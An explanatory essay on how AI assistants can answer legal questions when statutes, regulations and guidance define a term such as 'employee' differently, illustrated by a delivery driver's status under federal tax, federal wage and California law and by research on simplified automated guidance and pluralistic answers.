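# How AI assistants should answer when authoritative sources define a term differently

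## Why official sources define the same term differently

People ask AI assistants how the law applies to them, and many of these questions depend on the meaning of one word, such as "resident," "dependent," "tenant," or "employee." Official sources often give such a word more than one definition. An assistant that finds two can pick one, explain both, or refer the person to an agency or a lawyer. Each option has supporters, and the best choice depends largely on why the definitions differ.

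If a delivery driver in California asks an assistant, "Am I an employee?", the answer can depend on which law applies. Federal wage law, federal tax law and California labor law each have their own test, so the driver can be an employee under one and an independent contractor, a self-employed person who sells services to a company, under another. Under federal wage law, employees get the minimum wage and overtime pay, and contractors do not. Under federal tax law, a company withholds income tax from an employee's pay and covers half of the Social Security tax, while a contractor is responsible for paying all of both taxes. California labor law gives employees a higher minimum wage and makes employers reimburse work expenses such as fuel.

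### Which texts bind

Statutes, regulations and court rulings are all binding within their territory. Congress and the state legislatures pass statutes. Agencies issue regulations, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and a regulation binds much as a statute does if the legislature gave the agency power to make rules on that point. Courts decide disputes, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. For example, a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, binds federal trial judges in California. Those judges may consider a ruling from the federal appeals court in New Orleans, but they don't have to follow it. The California Supreme Court has the final say on what California's own statutes mean.

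Agencies also publish guidance, such as fact sheets, staff bulletins, and opinion letters that answer one party's question. An agency uses guidance to explain how it reads the law without going through the procedure that would make its reading binding. Secondary sources are works about the law, such as treatises, legal dictionaries, encyclopedias, and summaries on law firms' websites. Guidance and secondary sources are persuasive, which means a judge may learn from them but is free to disagree.

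A document's form is a poor guide to its legal authority. The federal Labor Department's test for contractors went through public comment and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules, so it looks like a binding regulation. Yet in the introductory statement of the eCFR's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), the department calls the contents its "general interpretations" and says it will follow them until the courts direct otherwise. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet 13* (2024) covers the same test in plainer words and ends with a notice that it lacks the force of law. The two documents have nearly the same content, though one is formatted as a regulation and the other as a leaflet, and neither can bind a judge.

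The department's interpretation can still determine whether the driver collects back pay, even though no judge has to accept it. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer who relied in good faith on the department's written interpretation has a defence against a claim for back pay, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. The eCFR text expressly invokes this protection.

Ranking federal law above state law does not settle the driver's question either. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, but Congress left states free to protect workers more generously than the federal wage statute does, so a California definition that makes more people employees does not conflict with federal law.

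### What "for purposes of this chapter" does

Legislatures define words for the purposes of particular laws. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal wage statute, defines its terms directly after the U.S. Code section titled *Congressional finding and declaration of policy*, which states Congress's aim of eliminating conditions that keep workers below a minimum standard of living. The definitions begin with "As used in this chapter", so they apply to that chapter and don't change what "employee" means in the tax code, in a state statute or in everyday English.

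Such clauses can be much narrower. In the same section of the U.S. Code, an employee is "any individual employed by an employer". But "for purposes of subsection (u)", the term excludes a farmer's parent, spouse, child or other immediate family working on the farm. Subsection (u) defines the "man-day", a unit for measuring how much farm work employees do. A farmer's daughter who picks strawberries for wages can therefore be an employee under the chapter generally but not when man-days are counted. The definitions differ because Congress used the same word both to protect workers and to measure farm work. A reader who takes either definition without its opening clause will misclassify the daughter for one of those purposes.

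### Three tests for one driver

The federal wage statute's definition is broad and not very informative. In the U.S. Code, to "employ" "includes to suffer or permit to work". Since the 1940s, courts have used the economic-reality test to decide whether a worker depends economically on the company for work or is in business for themselves. Judges weigh several factors, and the eCFR version lists six: the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through managerial skill, the investments on each side, how permanent the relationship is, how much control the company has, whether the work is integral to the company's business, and the worker's skill and initiative.

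Federal tax law uses the older common-law test, so named because judges developed it case by case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an employment relationship generally exists when the person receiving the services has "the right to control and direct the individual who performs the services". The right must cover both the result and "the details and means by which that result is accomplished". The regulation was still current when FindLaw (2025) reproduced it. A company with the right to give detailed orders is an employer even if it never gives any. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, lists the relevant kinds of instructions in *Behavioral control*: when and where to work, what tools to use, whom to hire as help, and where to buy supplies.

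(Even the tax code does not keep to one meaning. For Social Security tax, though not for income-tax withholding, Congress added certain drivers who distribute bakery goods, meat, vegetables, drinks other than milk, or laundry. A bread-van driver who fails the control test may be an employee for one federal tax and not the other.)

Section 2775 of California's Labor Code instead treats anyone who works for pay as an employee unless the hiring business proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test. Under A, the worker must be free from the company's control, both in the contract and in fact. Under B, the work must be "outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business". Under C, the worker must be "customarily engaged in an independently established trade, occupation, or business" of the same kind. The section's scope clause applies the test to the Labor Code, the Unemployment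 Insurance Code and the state's wage orders, which set pay and hours rules for each industry.

Suppose the driver carries parcels in a private van for a courier company in Sacramento. A dispatcher sets the shifts and the order of the stops, the company trains and disciplines its drivers, and no driver may work for a rival. This driver is an employee under all three tests.

In a looser arrangement, the driver picks the days, plans the route, can turn down parcels and may carry for competitors. The company requires only that each parcel arrive by six. But the driver has worked there five days a week for three years, at a rate per parcel that the company sets. For tax purposes the driver looks like a contractor, because the company controls the result but not how the work is done. Under federal wage law, that freedom also counts toward contractor status, but other facts favor employee status.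 Taking more jobs at a fixed rate generally does not count as managerial skill in the eCFR text, the relationship has no end date, and carrying parcels is the company's whole business. A judge who followed the six factors could well find that the driver is an employee. Under California law the driver is clearly an employee. The company fails part B, which is enough to decide the case, because delivering parcels is the usual course of a courier company's business.

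If the driver works through a delivery app with the same freedom, California's classification changes to contractor. In November 2020 the state's voters passed Proposition 22, which exempts app-based drivers from the ABC test if the company lets them choose their hours, refuse requests, and work for other apps and in other jobs. The measure also guarantees these drivers some pay and benefits. The California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. It does not affect the federal tests, under which the app driver's status is still disputed.

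In the final case, the driver has three vans, hired helpers and an advertising budget, and negotiates prices. Both federal tests point to a contractor. If the client is a courier company, part B of California's test still points to an employee, unless the two sides qualify for a statutory exemption for dealings between businesses, in which case an older test with many factors applies. If the client is a law firm that needs boxes moved, delivery is outside its usual business, and the driver can be a contractor under both federal tests and California's.

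| The driver's situation | Federal tax | Federal wage law | California Labor Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier company fixes shifts and stops | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Same company, free choice of days and route, fixed rate, three years | Probably contractor | Probably employee under the six factors | Employee |
| Same freedom, through a delivery app | Probably contractor | Arguable either way | Contractor, if Proposition 22's conditions hold |
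| Three vans, hired helpers, own prices, courier company as client | Contractor | Contractor | Employee, unless an exemption applies |

The driver in the second row could be right to file a federal tax return as a self-employed person and also right to claim unpaid overtime as an employee under California law.

### An unchanged statute and a changing rule

Congress wrote "suffer or permit to work" into the wage statute in 1938 and has never changed the phrase, but the Labor Department has repeatedly changed its interpretation of what the phrase means for contractors since January 2021.

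In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Labor adopted what it called "interpretive guidance" as a final rule. The rule had five factors and gave the most weight to two of them, control over the work and the opportunity for profit or loss. The Biden administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it, but a federal court in Texas struck down both the delay and the withdrawal, which restored the rule. The Department of Labor (2024) explained in a footnote that the office maintaining the Code of Federal Regulations never added the 2021 text because the department had withdrawn it before it took effect. The rule was therefore missing from the official compilation for about two years after the court's decision.

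The six-factor rule followed in January 2024 and took effect that March. In its preamble, published in *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), the Department of Labor describes weighing all the circumstances without giving any factor "predetermined weight". After the administration changed again, Harrison (2025), in *FLSA Independent Contractor Misclassification Enforcement Guidance*, told the department's investigators to stop using the 2024 analysis and work from a seven-factor fact sheet of July 2008 and a 2019 opinion letter on people who find jobs through an app. In that letter, *FLSA2019-6* (2019), the department had concluded that the workers were contractors. They designed their own schedules and could look for work on a competitor's platform at the same time. But Harrison left the 2024 rule in effect for private lawsuits, so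 from May 2025 a driver who complained to the department faced a different test from one who sued the company under the same statute.

On November 19, 2026, the Department of Labor announced another final rule, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), which replaces the 2024 analysis with one very close to that of 2021. The rule does not change the tax code's test or displace state law. Control and the opportunity for profit or loss are again the "core" factors. When both point to the same status, the department sees a substantial likelihood that it is the correct one, according to Randall's *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears* (2026). The rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is therefore not yet in effect,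 and the 2024 rule still applies in private lawsuits.

The differences can affect whether a driver counts as an employee. Under the 2024 text, a company that goes beyond what safety law requires and imposes its own customer-service standards may be exercising control, which counts toward employment. *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that under the new rule, holding a trucker to safety standards and agreed delivery deadlines generally does not count. A courier company that requires only delivery by six o'clock therefore has a stronger argument under the new rule that its drivers are contractors.

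### How much weight a court gives the agency

For forty years, this sort of reversal could bind the courts. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is unclear.

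The Court kept one important exception, for terms that Congress authorizes an agency to define. For those terms, a court checks only that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. One of the Court's examples was the wage statute's exemption for certain "companionship services" for elderly and infirm people, which the statute leaves the Secretary of Labor to define by regulation. The statute's definition of "employee" does not give the Secretary that power. An assistant would therefore get the home companion wrong if it assumed that courts no longer defer to agencies, and the driver wrong if it assumed that the Labor Department defines all the wage law's terms.

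The department's reading still has the weight that the Court described in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* in 1944. Workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime for nights they spent on call for fire alarms, and the Court considered how courts should treat the wage administrator's views on waiting time. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that those views did not bind the court but drew on experience and deserved attention. How much attention an interpretation deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent, all of which give the interpretation "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

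*Loper Bright* may change less for the driver than reported, because even under *Chevron* courts usually gave this kind of interpretation only *Skidmore* weight, which depends partly on the agency's consistency. The department has been very inconsistent. A judge may find the reasoning behind the 2026 rule convincing, but has little reason to adopt the interpretation just because it is the department's current one.

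### Four kinds of disagreement, and vagueness

Most of the conflicts so far are only apparent. The most common cause is that the definitions serve different purposes or apply in different places. The control test applies to taxes, and the ABC test applies to California labor law. If the driver moved to Texas with the same van, the ABC test would no longer apply. Both definitions are correct, so the assistant needs to find out whether the driver is asking about taxes or California labor law.

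Two definitions of a term can also both be correct if they apply to different periods. In California, app drivers came under the ABC test until mid-December 2020, when Proposition 22 took effect, and under Proposition 22 after that. A driver's claim for unpaid expenses from October 2020 therefore falls under the older definition, even if many current web pages give the newer one.

When two sources address the same question, place and date, the higher-ranking one prevails. *Black's Law Dictionary*, the standard American legal dictionary, defines "employee" mainly by the employer's right to control the details of the work. That definition is wrong for the courier driver's California overtime claim, and the Labor Code prevails over it without any weighing. Agencies' plain-language summaries call for the same caution because they sometimes depart from the law they summarize.

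A disagreement is open when rival definitions answer the same question for the same place and date, and no binding source settles which is right. The dispute over how to weigh the federal factors comes close to this. Suppose a driver chooses the hours and bids a price for each route, so both core factors suggest a contractor, but has carried one company's parcels for years, so permanence and the nature of the business suggest an employee. The driver is very likely a contractor on the 2026 reading but could be either on the 2024 reading. The department claimed that the federal appeals courts supported each reading. The Supreme Court has never set a single test, and the Ninth Circuit lists several factors, none decisive alone, which leaves room to argue that some usually matter more than others. A clear ruling from either court would turn this into a question of which source ranks higher.

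That dispute is about what the words of a 1938 statute mean, so the new rule's effective date of January 22 doesn't explain it. Congress could change the statute's meaning by amending it, but the department is only interpreting it. The statute will mean the same thing after January 22, though the department's position will change, and so will what an employer can safely rely on.

Vagueness is a different problem from these, because everyone agrees on the definition but nobody can be sure exactly which cases it covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover roller skates. In the driver's case, suppose the company suggests a route and allows any other, but its software offers fewer parcels to drivers who stray. The tax regulation is the only definition that applies, and rereading it doesn't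 settle whether this is a right to control the details of the work. Part B is similarly unclear if a furniture shop advertises free delivery and hires the driver to provide it. More facts or a ruling on a similar case may help, but a rival definition will not, so an assistant that answers a vague case by listing all three tests has misunderstood the problem. It needs calibration, which means that the confidence it states matches how often it is right.

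Many assistants get these sources through retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a stored collection and giving them to the language model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those documents and what it learned in training. In December 2026, a search on the driver's question could well return the six-factor rule, a fact sheet with a banner warning that investigators no longer apply it, a news report on a test that starts in January, and a tax agency page about control. All four can be accurate, but none contains the ABC test, which the Sacramento driver needs for a state overtime claim.

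## The case for giving the one definition that governs

A driver who asks "Am I an employee?" usually needs the answer to do something, such as file a tax return or claim overtime. An assistant that replies with three legal tests for employment leaves the driver to choose among them, which takes legal knowledge. On one view, the assistant should make that choice and give the driver the definition that legally governs the question for that place and date.

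The best argument for this view is that the law has usually already chosen between the definitions. Courts can't leave a case undecided because the sources conflict, so legal systems rank their sources and have rules for choosing between those of equal rank. Most of the conflict between the driver's three tests disappears under those rules, because each test belongs to a different law. A reply that "sources differ" on whether the Sacramento courier company's drivers are employees under California wage law would be wrong, since the binding sources agree. The driver would find the mistake hard to notice because the reply would sound careful.

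### How lawyers choose among sources

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes the rules that an AI system would have to follow to reason as a judge does. Which text governs depends on time and specificity as well as rank. Events fall under the version of the law in force when they happened, and parts of an amendment may take effect on different dates. A law written for a special situation displaces a general one, as a consumer protection act displaces general trade law. A newer law displaces an older one only if both have the same scope. For example, Proposition 22 is newer than California's ABC test, but it covers only app-based drivers, so an ordinary courier company can't use it.

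Once lawyers have the right text, they interpret it in an order that Linna and Linna call the doctrine of the sources of law. They start with the wording and read it in light of the legislature's purpose, which they look for in documents such as government bills. If parliament changed the bill, the committee's report replaces the original explanation. Court decisions and legal scholarship come next, each with whatever weight that legal system gives it. (American judges disagree about how far to trust legislative documents, so for the driver the wording and the binding rulings matter most.)

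### The procedure, step by step

For a question like the driver's, these rules come down to five steps.

1. Find out what the person wants to do with the answer, because the purpose picks out the statute. Starting here also avoids a circle. Linna and Linna point out that a system must know someone's legal status, such as "employee", before it can tell whether a special law applies, and the driver's status is the very thing in question.
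2. Establish where and when the events took place. For unpaid wages, the date that counts is when the driver did the work, which may be years before the driver asks.
3. Read the definition clause in that statute, including any opening words that limit its scope and any exceptions.
4. Look for rulings that bind the courts in that place. Only the core legal rule of a ruling binds, and judges don't label it, so the assistant has to separate it from the court's passing remarks. Agency guidance and secondary sources can help with the reading but can't override it.
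5. Apply the definition to the facts and ask for any that are missing. If a fact stays unknown, check which side would have to prove it.

The driver in the looser arrangement chooses the days and the route but has carried parcels for one courier company for three years at its fixed rate. In early December 2026, the driver asks about overtime for October. Both federal and California wage law cover overtime pay, and a driver who meets California's definition can claim under it whatever the federal answer is. The Labor Department's new test doesn't apply to October because it starts in January, and it interprets only the federal statute anyway.

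California's definition clause is the ABC test, which the California Supreme Court adopted for the state's wage orders in 2018 in *Dynamex*, a dispute over a delivery company's drivers. Part B requires the worker's job to be outside the company's usual business. This company's usual business is delivering parcels, so it fails part B, and that one fact is enough to settle the question. The company must also prove all three parts, so gaps in the driver's account of who controls what do little harm to the driver's case.

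The assistant can therefore answer that the driver is an employee under California wage law, give the reason in a sentence, and add that the amount due depends on the hours worked and any exemptions. A reply that covered every test would also have to explain the dispute over how to weigh the federal factors, which is the hardest part of the subject and doesn't help with this claim.

In the spring, the same driver asks how to file a federal tax return for 2026. California's test no longer applies, even though the driver works in Sacramento, because the question is about federal tax. The main federal definition of an employee for that tax year depends on whether the company has the right to control the details of the work. For Social Security tax, the assistant must also check an extra list of drivers, such as those who distribute bakery goods. The list doesn't mention parcels, and under a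 maxim that Linna and Linna describe, anything missing from a list falls outside it if the legislature meant the list to be complete. Courts decide the control question on all the facts, so no single ruling settles this driver's case. The company sets a deadline and leaves the rest to the driver, so the driver is probably self-employed for federal tax.

Both answers are short, and each is right only if it includes its scope. If the tax answer were just "you're a contractor", the driver might give up a good overtime claim.

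Linna and Linna doubt that current systems can carry out such steps reliably, because rank, date and specificity interact, so a system has to check them together. They recommend starting with simple cases. They tested no models, so their doubts rest on an analysis of the task and on other researchers' findings.

### Simplexity

An answer can also be clear because it leaves something out. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automated Agencies* (2023), use "simplexity" for official explanations that present the law as clear and simple without mentioning its complexity or changing the law to remove it. If an agency's leaflet leaves out an exception that Congress has not repealed, the law looks simpler than it is, and the people whom the exception covers get a wrong answer.

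The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied how federal agencies explain the law through automated tools. Their research ran from 2019 through 2023 (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*), and they did part of it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. They looked at the automated guidance of every federal agency, compared the two most developed kinds of tool with the law, and held ten interviews with officials in the fall of 2021.

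One of the two tools is the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The user picks a topic, answers set questions by choosing from a list of options, and gets an answer that IRS staff wrote in advance. Blank and Osofsky found that it was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but that it erred in both directions on harder ones.

In their first example, a car salesperson wants to deduct the cost of an MBA that could lead to a manager's job. The salesperson answers "no" to a question about whether the degree is a minimum requirement of the trade, and after a few more questions the tool's answer is that the cost is deductible. The tool gives no indication that the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others.

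In the second example, by contrast, a swimmer wins a university scholarship that requires her to stay eligible for meets and perhaps to appear at fundraising events. Her parents answer "All" to the tool's question about how much of the scholarship was payment for required services, and the tool classifies the scholarship as taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university wouldn't cancel it when the student can't take part. Whether the swimmer qualifies depends on the terms of her award, which the tool's questions didn't cover.

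The other tool, the immigration service's chatbot Emma, made a mistake even closer to the driver's problem. When a permanent resident asked about leaving the country for eight months, Emma answered that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. That is accurate, but a person who wants to become a citizen must also show five years of "continuous residence", and an absence of more than six months breaks it unless the applicant can prove otherwise. Emma's answer left this out, and the warning was on another page, several clicks away.

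The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed saw little of this. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. Some agencies counted fewer "I don't know" answers from their tool as progress.

The study can't show how often such errors happen. Blank and Osofsky chose the examples through legal analysis and did not interview users, and the tools had prewritten answers, whereas a language model composes its own. The examples also partly support the procedure. Step one would have caught Emma's mistake, and step four would have turned up the conflicting MBA cases and the scholarship ruling. Each error came from a skipped step, and the decision to give one answer did not by itself cause it. Supporters of the single definition should worry about why agencies skip steps. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that people don't read long answers,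 and a company that sells a chatbot has the same reason to keep its answers short.

### What happens to people who rely on the answer

If the salesperson claims the deduction and the IRS audits the return, the tool's answer does not bind the agency. The salesperson can owe the tax and interest, and possibly a penalty. One defense against penalties requires a "reasonable basis" in certain legal authorities, which do not include the tool. Another requires reasonable cause and good faith. Tax law professor Emily Cauble explains in *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) that relying on informal guidance may count toward that defense but doesn't guarantee it. In one case, the Tax Court rejected the defense for a lawyer who had relied on the instructions to a tax form.

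The swimmer's parents would pay too much tax, and they may never learn of the mistake because nobody audits a family for overpaying. If they discover it after the deadline for amending the return, they won't get more time for having relied on the tool. Blank and Osofsky object that these losses fall mostly on people without lawyers, since those with lawyers can plan from the law itself.

Many people expect more protection from following IRS guidance than they have. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 American adults about taxpayers who followed IRS guidance and turned out to be wrong. Depending on the scenario, 41% or 48% expected the taxpayer to escape a penalty, and 52% or 56% expected the taxpayer to get extra time to amend a return.

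Blank and Osofsky would let users rely on these tools as a defense against penalties. They would also let users hold the agency to fixed statements that don't depend on the user's answers. Cauble questions this distinction because the IRS wrote every question and option in its tool and could foresee every path through them. But Cauble also thinks it is probably untenable to let people pay less tax than they owe because the guidance was too generous.

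As Cauble notes, a tool that writes its own answers would be different because the agency couldn't predict them. A commercial assistant's answers are even further from official advice. Even the courier company's good-faith defense to a back-pay claim depends on the Labor Department's own written interpretation, not a chatbot's summary of it. If the assistant picks the wrong definition, the person who acted on it bears most of the consequences.

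### What readers do with the caveats

Leaving the caveats in has drawbacks too. IRS publications can run to hundreds of pages, and in 2021 the agency's staff answered only 11% of the calls they received. Without a plain answer, someone who has no adviser may get no answer at all. Blank and Osofsky accept that plain language helps people file returns and apply for benefits, and that an unqualified answer is easier to act on. Cauble cites an older experiment in which accounting students answered more questions correctly, and faster, from an explanation of a tax provision than from its text.

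Cauble's survey tested whether caveats help. Each respondent read about a taxpayer in one of four situations, and either real text from an IRS publication, questions and answers from the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an imagined call to the IRS helpline. The Interactive Tax Assistant usually left out or played down exceptions that the publication included. The table gives the share of respondents who came away with a wrong or possibly wrong view of the law.

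| Situation | Tax law | Publication | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle winner has the prize sent to a friend | Taxable | 43% | 29% |
| Aspiring model gets artificial teeth to look better | Not deductible | 47% | 91% |
| Patient whitens teeth discolored by chemotherapy | Possibly deductible | 78% | 95% |
| Patient travels to escape wildfire smoke on a doctor's advice | Possibly deductible | 77% | 53% |

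The raffle result supports giving a single definition. Both versions of the guidance included a line about people who refuse a prize, which didn't apply to someone who had sent the prize to a friend. The publication made the line more prominent, and more of its readers wrongly applied it. The artificial teeth result supports the opposite conclusion. The tool left out the rule that mattered, the general one against deducting cosmetic procedures, and nearly everyone who used it got the answer wrong.

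The publication included both the rule on cosmetic procedures and a short entry allowing artificial teeth, yet almost half of its readers still got the answer wrong. Many explained that the specific entry must prevail over the general one. They had arrived on their own at a rule lawyers use, but it didn't apply here. This is a serious problem for the idea that an assistant can just lay out the texts and let people choose. The readers also wouldn't have noticed their mistake. Between 53% and 75% of those with a wrong or possibly wrong view, depending on the group, were very or extremely confident, and the range was almost the same for those who were probably right.

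The survey has limits. The respondents were online volunteers with more education than the average American, and none of them used a chatbot. Cauble included no group without guidance and does not claim that informal guidance does more harm than good.

Leaving out an exception helps the people it doesn't cover but hurts those it does, so it matters whether the assistant knows which group the user is in. Someone writing a leaflet can't know this about each reader, but an assistant can ask the user and may then leave out the exception after confirming that it doesn't apply.

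But the assistant has to ask the right questions. Cauble observes that the IRS tool often phrased legal questions in ordinary words, such as whether a trade or business was "already established". Users answered them as questions of fact. "Does the company control how you work?" has the same flaw. An assistant would do better to ask who sets the order of the stops and what happens when the driver turns down a parcel.

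Unusual cases are harder. Cauble contrasts the IRS tool with a letter ruling, a formal answer for which the taxpayer pays a fee and must disclose all the relevant facts. That disclosure gives the IRS a real chance to notice that a case is exceptional. A chatbot user can type anything but may not know what is relevant. A driver who delivers bread is unlikely to say so, although it could change the answer for Social Security tax. The assistant has to find the bakery exception in step three and ask what the driver delivers.

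### Where one definition is enough

Giving only the governing definition works when definitions differ by purpose, place or date, as long as the assistant establishes which purpose, place and date the person means. It also works when one source outranks the other. The assistant can then safely leave out the other definition, unless the person is likely to use the answer for another purpose. If a driver asks only about tax, for example, the assistant should still add a sentence saying that wage law may treat the same work differently.

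When a term is vague, the procedure can identify the governing definition but not settle how it applies. For the furniture shop that advertises free delivery, it leads the driver to part B but can't settle whether the driver's work falls under it. Linna and Linna similarly point out that a system can't always look up how words such as "reasonable" apply. The assistant should still give the one definition, and then say how unsure it is about the result.

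The procedure fails at step four when the disagreement is unresolved. Suppose the driver moves to Arizona, which has no general overtime law of its own, and bids a price for each route while working for one company year after year. Federal law now governs the overtime claim, and no binding ruling settles how much each of its factors counts. The Labor Department's 2026 reading does not displace its 2024 one merely by being newer, because the rule that newer law displaces older law does not cover an agency's interpretations of the law.

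A judge who hears the driver's case must choose between the readings because, as Linna and Linna note, judges may not decline to decide. The judge's choice binds the driver and the company, whereas an assistant's choice binds nobody. If an assistant gives the driver the 2026 reading as "the definition", it commits simplexity, and the driver may drop a claim that a court could have upheld.

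## The case for setting out the disagreement

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour's *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the people and procedures through which the meaning would otherwise be debated and a choice justified. An assistant makes this mistake when it picks one reading for the Arizona driver. It could instead show the driver both readings and explain that the choice between them is still open.

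### What a single reading can cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the harms into three levels: process, output and ecosystem. At the level of process, people lose the chance to reason about a term, and the power to settle it moves to whoever built the model. In one of their examples, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", because an insurance dispute seemed to turn on that word. The chatbot replied that it can, with a tidy explanation. A judge would ordinarily compare rival definitions and defend a choice in public, where others can criticize it. (Newsom did describe the exchange in a signed opinion, and the court decided the case on other grounds. A driver's chat has no such audience.)

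An answer that hides a disagreement over a term misleads the user who acts on it. A hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name presented as fact, though the name depends on whether the model ranked applicants by productivity, leadership or fit with the team. The manager might have chosen a different criterion but doesn't learn that there was a choice.

Together, many such answers change how everyone uses a word. If social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic", the model's interpretation of the word becomes part of the dataset, and later studies treat the labels as truth. Similarly, if drivers and courier companies all consult the same few models, one interpretation of the wage statute could become the rule they follow in practice, even if no court has adopted it.

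A friend or a personnel manager may also give the driver just one reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer three reasons why it is different when a model does so:

- People can ask a model anything, at any hour, for almost nothing, so a habit of picking one reading affects a very large number of answers.
- People often take a model's polished reply as final, whereas they are perhaps more likely to treat another person's answer as something to think about or argue with.
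- Courts and agencies settle meanings through recognized procedures and under their own names, so people can appeal or contest the result. A model's answer usually comes with no such procedure.

There is some evidence for the first two. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on each of five subjects, including legal matters. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, reports that people rely on AI legal advice because it reads like a lawyer's and sounds reassuring. But it also describes users taking the advice to a forum where others point out its errors, so some people don't treat it as final. Friends and blogs lack a court's procedure too, so a model's lack of it matters mainly because so many people ask models.

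Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often the harms occur. They exclude terms with several senses of which only one is clearly correct, and they accept that a model must often pick a reading to be useful. These limits remove much of the conflict with the view that an assistant should give the one governing definition. The Sacramento courier driver's question about California overtime, for example, falls outside their argument because the ABC test governs it.

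The remaining cases involve open disagreement, as in Arizona, or vagueness, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues count as a form of ambiguity. For a vague case, such as the furniture shop's driver, they want "a brief map of the gray zone", meaning an explanation of the reasons on each side. The shop sells furniture, which suggests that delivery is outside its usual business, but it also advertises delivery to every customer.

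### How many readings to include

An assistant that sets out a disagreement needs a way to decide which readings to include. In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to any question put to a model. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and a response shows Overton pluralism if it includes all of those answers and no others.

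Popular agreement is a poor test of what the law is. Nearly all the users of the IRS tool in Cauble's survey wrongly concluded that the artificial teeth were deductible. For a legal question, the window should instead contain the readings a court could still adopt without contradicting a binding source. That gives two readings for the Arizona driver and one for the Sacramento driver's overtime.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics and values. Each person wrote their view on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their view. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On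 gun control, they found six views. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if about two-thirds of the participants held one of those two.

The eight models, from 2024 and 2025, had an average coverage score of 0.39. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight covered it, the score still reached only 0.69. Models that covered more views also tended to look more politically slanted in an earlier survey, though that comparison included only seven models. An answer can seem neutral because it gives one bland view and leaves out the rest.

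A model can raise this score by adding views, including bad ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity:

- coverage = defensible views in the answer ÷ all defensible views
- validity = defensible views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose an assistant gives the Arizona driver the Labor Department's 2024 reading, its 2026 reading, California's ABC test and a dictionary definition. Only the two federal readings are defensible for this claim, so coverage is 2/2 but validity is 2/4. If the assistant gives only the 2026 reading, validity is 1/1 but coverage falls to 1/2. The driver needs an answer that gives both federal readings and no others, which scores 1 on both measures.

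*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A driver who writes "I'm pretty sure I'm a contractor" may therefore be less likely to hear the case that they are an employee.

### Three ways to present it

The same definitions can leave a reader with very different impressions, depending on how the assistant arranges them. Take the Sacramento driver who chooses the days and the route and asks only "Am I an employee?" An unranked list might read:

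Sources define "employee" differently. Under California's Labor Code, most people who work for pay are employees. The IRS looks at who controls how a person works. A leading legal dictionary and several law firms' websites also define the term by control.

Every sentence is accurate, but three of the four kinds of source point to control, so the driver is likely to conclude "contractor". That is wrong for a California overtime claim. A list ranked by legal weight corrects part of this:

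> You are an employee under California's Labor Code and probably a contractor under the federal tax regulation. Both are binding, but the dictionary and the law firms' websites have no legal force.

The driver now knows to ignore the dictionary, but still has two binding texts with opposite results. Legal rank can't decide between them because they govern different things. A conditional answer ties each result to its use:

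> You are an employee for overtime under California law, but you are probably self-employed for federal income tax. If you get your parcels through a delivery app, your status under California law may be different.

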